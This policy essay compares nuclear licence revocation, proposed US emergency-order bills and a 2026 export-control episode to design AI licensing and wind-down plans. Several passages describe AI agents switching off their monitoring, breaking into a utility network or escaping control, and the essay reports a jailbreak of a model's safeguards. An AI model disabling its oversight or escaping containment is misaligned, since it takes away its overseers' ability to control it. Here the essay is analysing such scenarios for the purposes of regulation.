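Inspectors also can't detect a training run at a site they don't know about. With 10,000 of the same chips, a developer could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Such a site would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and might not look unusual from outside.

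Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at the same complex that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors collect dust and soil samples that a laboratory can test for traces of uranium enrichment.

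Training a model leaves no such traces. An AI authority would have to look for unusual electricity use, listen to whistleblowers, and compare chip makers' sales records with its inspectors' chip counts. If 10,000 chips were missing, the authority would know to look for them, but not in which country.

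## Grounds for suspension and revocation, and the procedure

An authority that discovers a secret training run, or chips missing from a data center, needs legal grounds and a procedure for acting against the licensee. American nuclear law has both. The grounds date from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and are general enough to fit an AI license with a few additions.

### The nuclear grounds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may revoke, suspend or modify a reactor license, in whole or in part, on any of four grounds listed in 10 CFR 50.100, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*. The wording closely follows the Atomic Energy Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

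A **material false statement** is a false statement that could influence the regulator's decision, made either in the license application or in a later statement of fact that the law requires. An AI developer would make one by telling the authority that its monitoring covered every agent when the monitoring left out a whole class of training runs. The NRC decided in 1976 that a statement can qualify even if the operator honestly believes it, and that an omission can also qualify. That rule is harsh on honest mistakes, so an AI license should reserve revocation for deliberate falsehoods.

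The authority could suspend or revoke a license over **conditions that would have justified refusing it**, even if nobody has done anything wrong. It could learn of them through a report, an inspection or any other means. Suppose researchers publish a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards so that it helps people make a bioweapon. If the authority would not have licensed a developer whose model had that weakness, it could act even though the developer had met every license condition.

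**Failure to operate as licensed.** This ground would apply if a developer let agents run unsupervised beyond the authority's approved limit, or trained a larger model than its safety case covered.

One ground is **breach of the law, the license or an order**. The clearest AI example is a developer that continues a training run after an order to stop. This ground is broad and technically covers even a form filed late. A breach allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act, and the NRC decides how severely.

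### When new knowledge is enough

A reactor's hazards change slowly, so new knowledge rarely puts a nuclear license at risk. It could often do so for an AI developer's license. If each month carried a 3 percent chance of a finding that would have justified refusing the license, the chance of at least one such finding in five years would be about 84 percent (1 − 0.97^60).

The finding might even result from the developer's own success. An authority could license a company on the understanding that none of its models can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and a few months later the company could train one that can. The company would have broken no rule, but the authority might never have granted the license had it known the company would build such a model.

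Taken literally, this ground would make every AI license revocable at any time, and few investors would pay for a data center on those terms. Revocation would also be a poor response to the hazard, because a new way of defeating one developer's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too. Nuclear regulators usually change the requirements for everyone instead. After the discovery of the cavity at Davis-Besse in 2002, the NRC ordered other operators to inspect their reactor lids too, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

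An NRC rule also protects operators from constant change. The agency must normally show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection of the public. An AI authority would need similar restraint but a faster timetable. It could publish the finding, restrict the affected models at once and give every licensee 60 days to fix the weakness. It would revoke a license only if the developer could not or would not fix the weakness.

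This ground is the easiest to abuse because it requires no fault. An official who disliked a company could claim to have learned something new. Except in an emergency, the authority should have to base the finding on a test that a second laboratory has reproduced.

### Grounds an AI license would add

Nuclear law treats a refused inspection as a breach like any other. An AI license should make refusal a separate ground for immediate suspension, because a developer can delete logs while its lawyers argue about access. In a 1979 precedent from American traffic law, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's license without a prior hearing after the driver refused a breath test. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the case in its analysis of how the US Constitution would limit AI licensing. An AI developer's suspension should end once the inspectors have seen what they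 asked to see, so a developer with nothing to hide could end it within a day.

An unapproved change of control matters because the authority licensed a company under particular owners. The rule should cover more than the sale of a majority of the shares, since a compute provider that lends a developer billions of dollars might obtain a veto over which models the developer releases without owning any shares. The authority could bar whoever gained control from using their new rights until it had reviewed the deal, and revoke the license only if the parties refused to comply. Stopping the developer's work would be an odd remedy, since its safety staff may have had no part in the deal.

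The theft of model weights should trigger an automatic halt to new training and new copies until the developer knows how the thief got in. Revocation would punish the victim of a crime and discourage other victims from reporting thefts. It would make sense if the developer had neglected the security measures in its license or had hidden the theft. It would also make sense for a developer that deliberately published weights it was required to protect.

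### From a warning to revocation

The NRC usually begins with a notice of violation, which identifies the breach and requires the operator to explain and correct it. In May 2003, the NRC sent one to the Salem plant in New Jersey for not preventing repeated turbocharger failures in its emergency diesel generators. The NRC can take stronger measures if the breach is more serious or the operator doesn't fix it.

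| Step | Effect | Nuclear example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | The licensee must explain and correct the breach | Salem, 2003 | A late quarterly report |
| Fine | The licensee pays but keeps operating | Davis-Besse, 2005 | A monitoring gap left open after a warning |
| Amendment | The license permits less, or requires more | The order drafted for Davis-Besse in 2001 | A lower limit on unsupervised agents |
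| Suspension | Some or all licensed activity stops for a time | Peach Bottom, 1987 | No new training until the developer traces a theft |
| Revocation | The license ends | No known case for a power reactor | Managers who order staff to falsify safety tests |

The NRC can also act against individuals. In January 2006 it barred a former Davis-Besse engineering manager from the nuclear industry for at least five years, effective immediately, although an NRC hearing board later set the order aside. An AI authority would find this power useful, because a manager who falsified test results might otherwise move to another licensee.

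US agencies ordinarily can't suspend or revoke a license without first giving the licensee a chance to comply. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), which covers federal licenses generally, the agency must tell the licensee in writing what conduct might justify suspension or revocation, then let it show that it complies or start complying. The exceptions are willful violations and cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The NRC gives holders of licenses for radioactive materials the same protection before it modifies a license.

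A careless developer that fixed its monitoring after a warning would therefore keep its license, which seems right for a first offense. But a developer could break the same condition every few months and fix the problem each time. An AI license could address this by allowing only one chance to comply for each type of violation in, say, two years. The "public interest" exception is also a weakness, because an official could apply it to almost anything a frontier developer does. The license should name the emergencies that qualify.

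The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on a suspension or revocation if anyone whose interests the decision may affect requests one. In AI, that could include business customers and perhaps rivals, so the authority would need rules to ensure that a hearing ends before the disputed model leaves the market.

### Whether a reactor has ever lost its license

The NRC appears never to have revoked a power reactor's operating license for cause. The closest case did not involve misconduct. Three Mile Island Alert's *Comments requested on Peach Bottom Atomic Power Stations License rollback* reports that on February 24, 2022, the Commission reversed license renewals it had granted to four reactors, two at Turkey Point in Florida and two at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The problem was the wording of the environmental review behind the renewals. The licenses stayed in force, but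 their end dates moved from the early 2050s to the early 2030s, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*.

The NRC has preferred to keep plants shut until their operators improve. In 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) describes how the NRC kept the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska shut until its owner had corrected known safety problems. The group contrasts this with Diablo Canyon in California, where the NRC let two reactors keep running despite what the group considered an unresolved earthquake hazard.

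A regulator has sensible reasons to stop short of revocation. A suspended operator earns nothing from the plant, so it has a strong reason to make repairs, and somebody still has to look after the radioactive material. Suspension has also been used for decades, while revocation has never really been tested in the nuclear industry, so nobody knows how it would work against a large operator that resisted it. An AI authority that copied the power would face the same uncertainty.

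Fort Calhoun was already shut for refueling when its worst problems emerged. A regulator can refuse a restart much more easily than it can stop a plant that is running and making money, as the NRC found at Davis-Besse.

### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found signs of leaks from cracked nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked other operators to inspect for similar cracks, shutting down by December 31 to do so if they hadn't already. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that by late fall only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not complied.

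NRC staff drafted an *Order Modifying License* that would have taken effect immediately. Their memorandum of November 21, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (2001), dealt with issuing it. The operator, FirstEnergy, replied that the plant could run safely until its planned refueling at the end of March. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC set the order aside and accepted February 16, 2002 as a compromise shutdown date.

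On March 7, during that shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered the cavity. It went through more than six inches of steel and left only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurized water. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, called the cavity the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

Officials disagreed about why the order never went out. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The chairman replied a week later in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the commissioners unanimously accepted part of one finding and considered the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The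 NRC (2004) later also complained that GAO's draft report wasn't balanced.

The commissioners had a reasonable case. Nobody at the agency knew about the cavity, FirstEnergy had misled it about earlier inspections, and no accident happened during the extra weeks. But the staff wanted the shutdown because they couldn't tell what condition the lid was in. An inspection in December would have exposed damage that had been growing for years.

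The NRC's position was also weak because of how it had set the deadline. One of its officials told Ideastream that December 31 had never been a regulatory requirement. FirstEnergy therefore broke no rule by running past it, and the NRC had to justify stopping the plant. An AI license could reverse this by making the inspection deadline a license condition. The developer would have to stop using the model on that date unless an official of the authority signed a written extension giving the reasons, even if the aim was to spare the company expense.

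Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, supervised by a special NRC panel, about two years after FirstEnergy found the cavity. FirstEnergy kept its license throughout.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

An emergency order stops an activity before the full review takes place. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Secretary could act before any harm happened, as long as the risk was present or impending.

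The order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. It could also end automatically if the developer put specified safeguards in place. The Secretary must describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the order. The order must also describe any repairs that could remove the danger.

The process has two stages. The first is a provisional order, which needs only the Secretary's preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to allow them, and must explain why in writing. The order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

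A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order at any point, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order but also picks the hearing officer. Courts can review the order only once it is final. The case goes to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order stays in force unless that court suspends it. The judge may overturn the order if it is unlawful or unreasonable, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently.

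Anyone bound by the order who breaks it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be able to afford the fine. Its managers would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued in court that the Commerce Department's export controls were an unauthorized emergency order. The government could still have replied that the controls rested on other grounds, so the clause would limit such actions but not prevent all of them.

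### Emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident that the bill requires developers to report, so a test showing that a model could escape would not be enough.

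The Secretary may then order action proportionate to the incident, from suspending certain accounts to shutting the model down. The developer must preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection.

A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations of the bill up to $2 million a day. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one.

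### One incident under both bills

Suppose that on March 1 a developer's agents, while doing ordinary work inside the company, switch off their monitoring and break into an electric utility's control network. The model is already on sale and earned more than $500 million last year, so both bills cover it. The developer notices the same day and reports to both departments by March 4. Each department orders a full shutdown on March 5. The table treats each bill as if it alone were law.

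| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect, and the developer may seek court review |
| March 7 | | Last day to ask for reconsideration |
| March 12 | | Answer due, with silence counting as refusal |
| March 15 | Last day to request a hearing | |
| April 14 | Decision due after the hearing | |
| April 19 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it; court review of the final order begins | |
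| May 4 | | Last day to go to court |
| July 18 | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order still in force |

The developer would get to court sooner under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the government would never have to justify the order again. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would wait up to 45 days for a court, but the Secretary would then need new reasons every 90 days. The FRONTIER Act is therefore better for a developer that has fixed the problem.

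The timing would have differed more if the danger had been discovered before the attack. If the developer's own tests had shown on February 20 that the agents were likely to break out, the Commerce Department could have acted that day, but the Department of Homeland Security would have had to wait for the break-in.

Congress would have to amend at least one of the bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would override other federal powers to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer would argue that those powers include the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act.

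Both bills act on models, and neither ends a developer's right to operate. A FRONTIER Act order also covers models derived from the suspended one, and it binds the company's successors and anyone who knowingly helps it. But the developer could keep training and selling unrelated models while the order is in force. A company that received five emergency orders in two years would have the same legal right to start its next training run as a company that received none. Under a license, the authority could treat those five orders together as grounds for revocation.

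### Proof before the order or after it

Anthropic has proposed requiring the government to petition a federal court before it can block a model. The proposal is in a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet a threshold much like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

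According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

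Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the draft sets no standards for who may be an evaluator, so a weak one might miss evidence the department would need for its petition. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other issues.

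Hashim attributes the draft to a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". That seems fair after the events of June, and the company's fear is reasonable. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court needn't be slow. But a judge who must settle every technical question afresh, in a field where specialists disagree, will usually want more time than there is after a model escapes.

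Under the Senate draft, the government could instead block a model first, and the company would then have to go to court to challenge the decision. Stan reports that developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. When the terms became known in September, negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. Delay under Anthropic's draft would leave the public at risk if a model really is dangerous, while delay under the Senate draft would harm the developer if the government is wrong.

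### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American developer that lost its license would probably claim that the government had violated its freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it.

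A license to offer a model could therefore count as a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. Courts accept such licensing schemes if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify a refusal. The FRONTIER Act does well on prompt decisions but less well on the other requirements. It postpones court review, and the developer then has to show the court that the order was unreasonable.

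The government has a stronger case for restricting what a model can do than what it can say. A rule against bioweapon instructions might face the strictest test, which requires a rule to be narrow and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher still think it could survive. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either planned to attack the United States. Mark and Scher worried that loss of control might seem too abstract to some judges, but the Hugging Face break-in has since made it easier for the government to argue that the risk is concrete.

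The U.S. Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something valuable. Georgia had suspended uninsured drivers' licenses after accidents without considering fault, and in 1971 the Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing on the driver's possible liability first. Mark and Scher infer that an AI developer would normally get a hearing before losing its license, but that the government could act first in an emergency, as it can when seizing diseased food.

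They also suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that developers don't gain a permanent entitlement. The authority would then not have to prove grounds for revocation, but a hostile government could easily get rid of a company by refusing to renew its license. US law offers some protection, since an existing license for a continuing activity stays in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application. An AI authority should also have to give reasons for refusing to renew.

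Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would owe a developer compensation for what it had spent on a blocked model. Compensation for mistaken orders would discourage politically motivated orders, but it would also make officials hesitate over justified ones, as concern about FirstEnergy's finances may have done in 2001.

### Fast action and political abuse

How much evidence an authority needs should depend on how long the order lasts. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm H, a mistaken suspension would do harm D, and p is the probability that the danger is real. If the suspension would prevent the catastrophe, it is worth ordering when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p is greater than D / (H + D).

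If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a mistaken halt would cost $1 billion a week, a one-week halt is worthwhile when the danger has at least a 1 percent chance of being real. A 45-day halt requires a chance of about 6 percent, a 90-day halt about 11 percent, and a revocation that destroyed $500 billion of value 83 percent. The dollar figures are invented, and a worse catastrophe would lower all these percentages, but longer orders would still require stronger evidence.

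The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern, because it requires a fuller finding for a final order than for a provisional one. But a provisional order can close a business for 45 days, which is a long time to rely on one official's preliminary view. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the department's head of AI security but can ignore the advice. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the bill requires publication only of final orders.

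A vindictive official could also exploit a gap in the bill, which lets courts review a provisional order only after a final order has followed it. A Secretary could suspend a company's main model just before a product launch, let the order lapse after 45 days and never issue a final one. No court could then review the decision on its facts, because the bill's only exception is for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional.

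A developer could sue for unequal treatment under the US Constitution if the authority suspended its model over a weakness that it tolerated in a rival's. Mark and Scher describe a case from 2000 in which the Supreme Court let a homeowner bring such a claim against an Illinois village. The village had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before it would connect her to the water supply, though it required only 15 feet from others. Mark and Scher consider such claims unlikely to succeed, but they advise regulators to document the evidence behind each refusal.

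A shorter first stage would be a better protection. The authority could stop a model for seven days on its own. A judge with independent technical advisers would then have to confirm that there was enough evidence to continue the halt, and a full hearing would follow within 45 days. Revocation would always require a full hearing, since there is no need to hurry once the dangerous activity has stopped. Seven days might be too short if the developer withheld its logs, so the halt should continue automatically as long as the developer refuses to let inspectors in.

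## What a shutdown does to customers, and how services could continue

A suspension order binds the developer, but its customers also lose the service, usually with no chance to object first. The closest real example is from June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and the company switched both off worldwide the same evening.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

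Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. A source familiar with the company said the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a security threat.

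The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

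The letter's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

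Access returned in two steps. On June 26 the department dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

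According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

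These undertakings look a lot like license conditions. But no statute sets them out, and nobody has said how the department would decide that Anthropic had broken one.

### Security measure or political pressure

The administration says it acted reluctantly after the company dismissed a serious warning. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a source close to the company denied any refusal.

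Officials' trust in Anthropic had already weakened. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that officials had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

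Critics point to a feud that began months earlier. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism.

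That ruling doesn't settle the motive for the June order, which came from a different department under a different law. Anthropic's own tests are a bigger problem for the administration. Every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the government restricted Fable for a capability that models still on sale also had. But even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

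Outsiders can't tell which of the two readings is right because the government published neither the order nor its legal basis when it acted, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out. A licensing authority should publish in advance what kind of jailbreak justifies a suspension. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that weaker models can match would score low on the first measure.

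The legal basis was also questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A license that covered access to the model directly would avoid that argument.

### What the order left in place

The June order was an export control on two models. It did not revoke a developer's right to operate, and no such right existed to revoke. Anthropic kept its weights, staff and compute and went on selling its other models, and the order did not stop it from training new ones.

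The control let American employees keep using both models inside the company but barred foreign employees from using Mythos until June 26 and Fable until June 30. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A suspension under a license should therefore exempt repair work from the start. It should also cover risky internal use by everyone, since an agent that escapes from a company's servers is equally dangerous regardless of its user's nationality.

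Access ended quickly because customers used the models on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, and because the company shut off access itself. Anthropic had good reasons to obey, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to get its models back. A developer that had permanently lost its license would have fewer reasons to obey.

The order was both too broad and too narrow. It was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. It named only two models, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organizations with the earlier Mythos Preview kept their access. A license could require developers to have controls in place before an emergency that let them restrict access by country, customer and type of task.

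Within two days of the ban, more than a hundred technology and security executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift it, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Some companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The company claimed that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

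Legion had an interest in making the harm sound severe. Fable had been available for only three days, and most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Revoking Anthropic's license would have removed that model too, along with services that companies had spent years building on. Losing Fable created this much pressure in a weekend, so an authority that revoked a major developer's license would face much more.

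### The Pentagon's six months

The earlier federal ban is better evidence of how long customers need. Trump allowed agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Many civilian agencies didn't wait. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. These agencies may have depended on it less, or may not have wanted to look slow.

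The Pentagon took longer. In mid-June, about 15 weeks after the ban, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). At a steady pace, the full move would take about 23 weeks, just inside the deadline. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the Pentagon had an incentive to report good progress and organizations tend to leave the hardest systems until last. A hospital network with less money and fewer engineers could hardly be expected to switch in a month.

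The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. A revocation order addressed only to the developer would stop the service the developer runs centrally, but copies installed on customers' systems would keep running until the customers removed them.

### Taking over a nuclear plant

Under American nuclear law, a plant can keep running after its operator loses its license if the public needs it. Under 42 U.S.C. 2238, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may order that someone take possession of the plant and run it if the Commission finds that "the public convenience and necessity" requires it. The Commission must first consult the relevant state or federal regulator, which for a power station would normally be the one responsible for electricity supply. The arrangement lasts as long as the need does, or until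 a new license takes effect, and the owner receives fair compensation for the use of its property.

This power means a company can lose its license without a city losing its electricity. But it appears never to have been used for a commercial reactor, since none is known to have lost its license for cause. The Commission would also need qualified people to run the plant, and in practice most would have to be its existing employees.

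For AI, a takeover makes sense when the authority has lost confidence in the company's managers, for instance because they falsified safety tests. Somebody else could run the same models with the same engineers and better supervision. A change of operator doesn't help if the model itself is dangerous, for instance because it keeps escaping its controls, and such a model shouldn't stay in service just because a hospital relies on it.

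### Banks' plans for their own failure

Bank regulators have a similar problem, because closing a large bank can hurt people who did nothing wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for failing in an orderly way. In its plan, a bank identifies the services that others depend on and explains how they could keep running while the rest of the bank closes, including the money and staff they would need.

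Regulators can reject a plan and restrict the bank until it writes a better one. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Wells Fargo's second attempt also fell short, so in December they barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses, a penalty narrow enough that they were willing to use it. The bank satisfied them in April 2017.

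The record in real bank failures is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on Friday, March 10, 2023, the US deposit insurer moved its business into a temporary bank, and customers could reach their money on Monday. Another bank bought most of the business two weeks later. But the government had to guarantee every deposit, including those above the insured limit. That same month, the Swiss government had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by public money.

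Models are also harder to replace than bank accounts. A dollar is worth the same at any bank, but a hospital that has tested one model for summarizing patient records would have to test a substitute before trusting it.

### A wind-down plan for an AI developer

An AI license could require a wind-down plan that combines the nuclear takeover power with the banks' advance planning. The authority would approve the plan before granting the license and review it each year.

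| Part of the plan | What the developer prepares | What happens on revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice periods | A list of critical customers, such as hospitals and power grids | Critical customers get up to six months, others 30 days |
| Fallback model | A tested substitute from another licensee | Customers move to it, immediately if the revoked model is dangerous |
| Temporary operator | A contract with an outside company whose staff have passed security checks | It runs the existing service on the existing servers |
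| Money | A trust fund the developer cannot touch | The fund pays for compute and staff |

The authority should set and publish its criteria for the list of critical customers in advance. In June, officials decided who got Mythos back first, and the Center for American Progress warned that an administration could use such a power to give one party's committee better AI than the other's. Every organization on the June list was American, and European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". An international authority would therefore need to let each member state nominate critical customers.

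Rival developers would need spare capacity to take over the revoked developer's customers. Suppose the revoked developer handles 30 percent of all AI use and two rivals handle 35 percent each. If the rivals split its work equally, each must grow by about 43 percent (15 ÷ 35), which neither could do overnight. If critical customers such as hospitals account for a tenth of that work, each rival needs only about 4 percent more capacity to serve them. A continuity plan is therefore much more likely to work for critical customers than for everyone else.

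Compute providers are the obvious candidates for temporary operator, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Anthropic's models through their own clouds, but they are also investors, rivals or both. It would look bad for Amazon to report a fault in a model and then take over the business, even if the report was honest. Another developer would have the right skills but would learn a competitor's secrets. A contractor with no models of its own might be the least bad choice, if the original engineers stayed and took instructions from it. The operator should run the models where the weights are already stored, since moving them would create another copy to protect.

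The fund can be fairly small. If running all of the developer's services costs $500 million a month, running a tenth of them for six months costs $300 million, before subtracting what their customers pay. The developer would have to pay into the fund while still healthy. Nuclear operators already set money aside this way to dismantle their plants.

### Whether the plan would make revocation credible

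A wind-down plan could easily make revocation slower without making it more likely. If service continues for six months, the company can use that time to lobby, sue and wait for a friendlier government. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much of the danger continues in the meantime.

Suppose that immediate revocation would prevent $20 billion of expected harm but cost customers $30 billion. A sensible authority wouldn't revoke, and the developer would know it. Now suppose a plan cuts customers' losses to $5 billion, while the services that continue cause $4 billion of the harm during the six months. Revocation then has a net benefit of $11 billion. But if the developer may also keep training and using its newest models internally, and $16 billion of the $20 billion in harm occurs in those six months, revocation has a net cost of $1 billion. The figures are invented, but they show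 why the plan has to stop training and internal use of the newest models on the first day.

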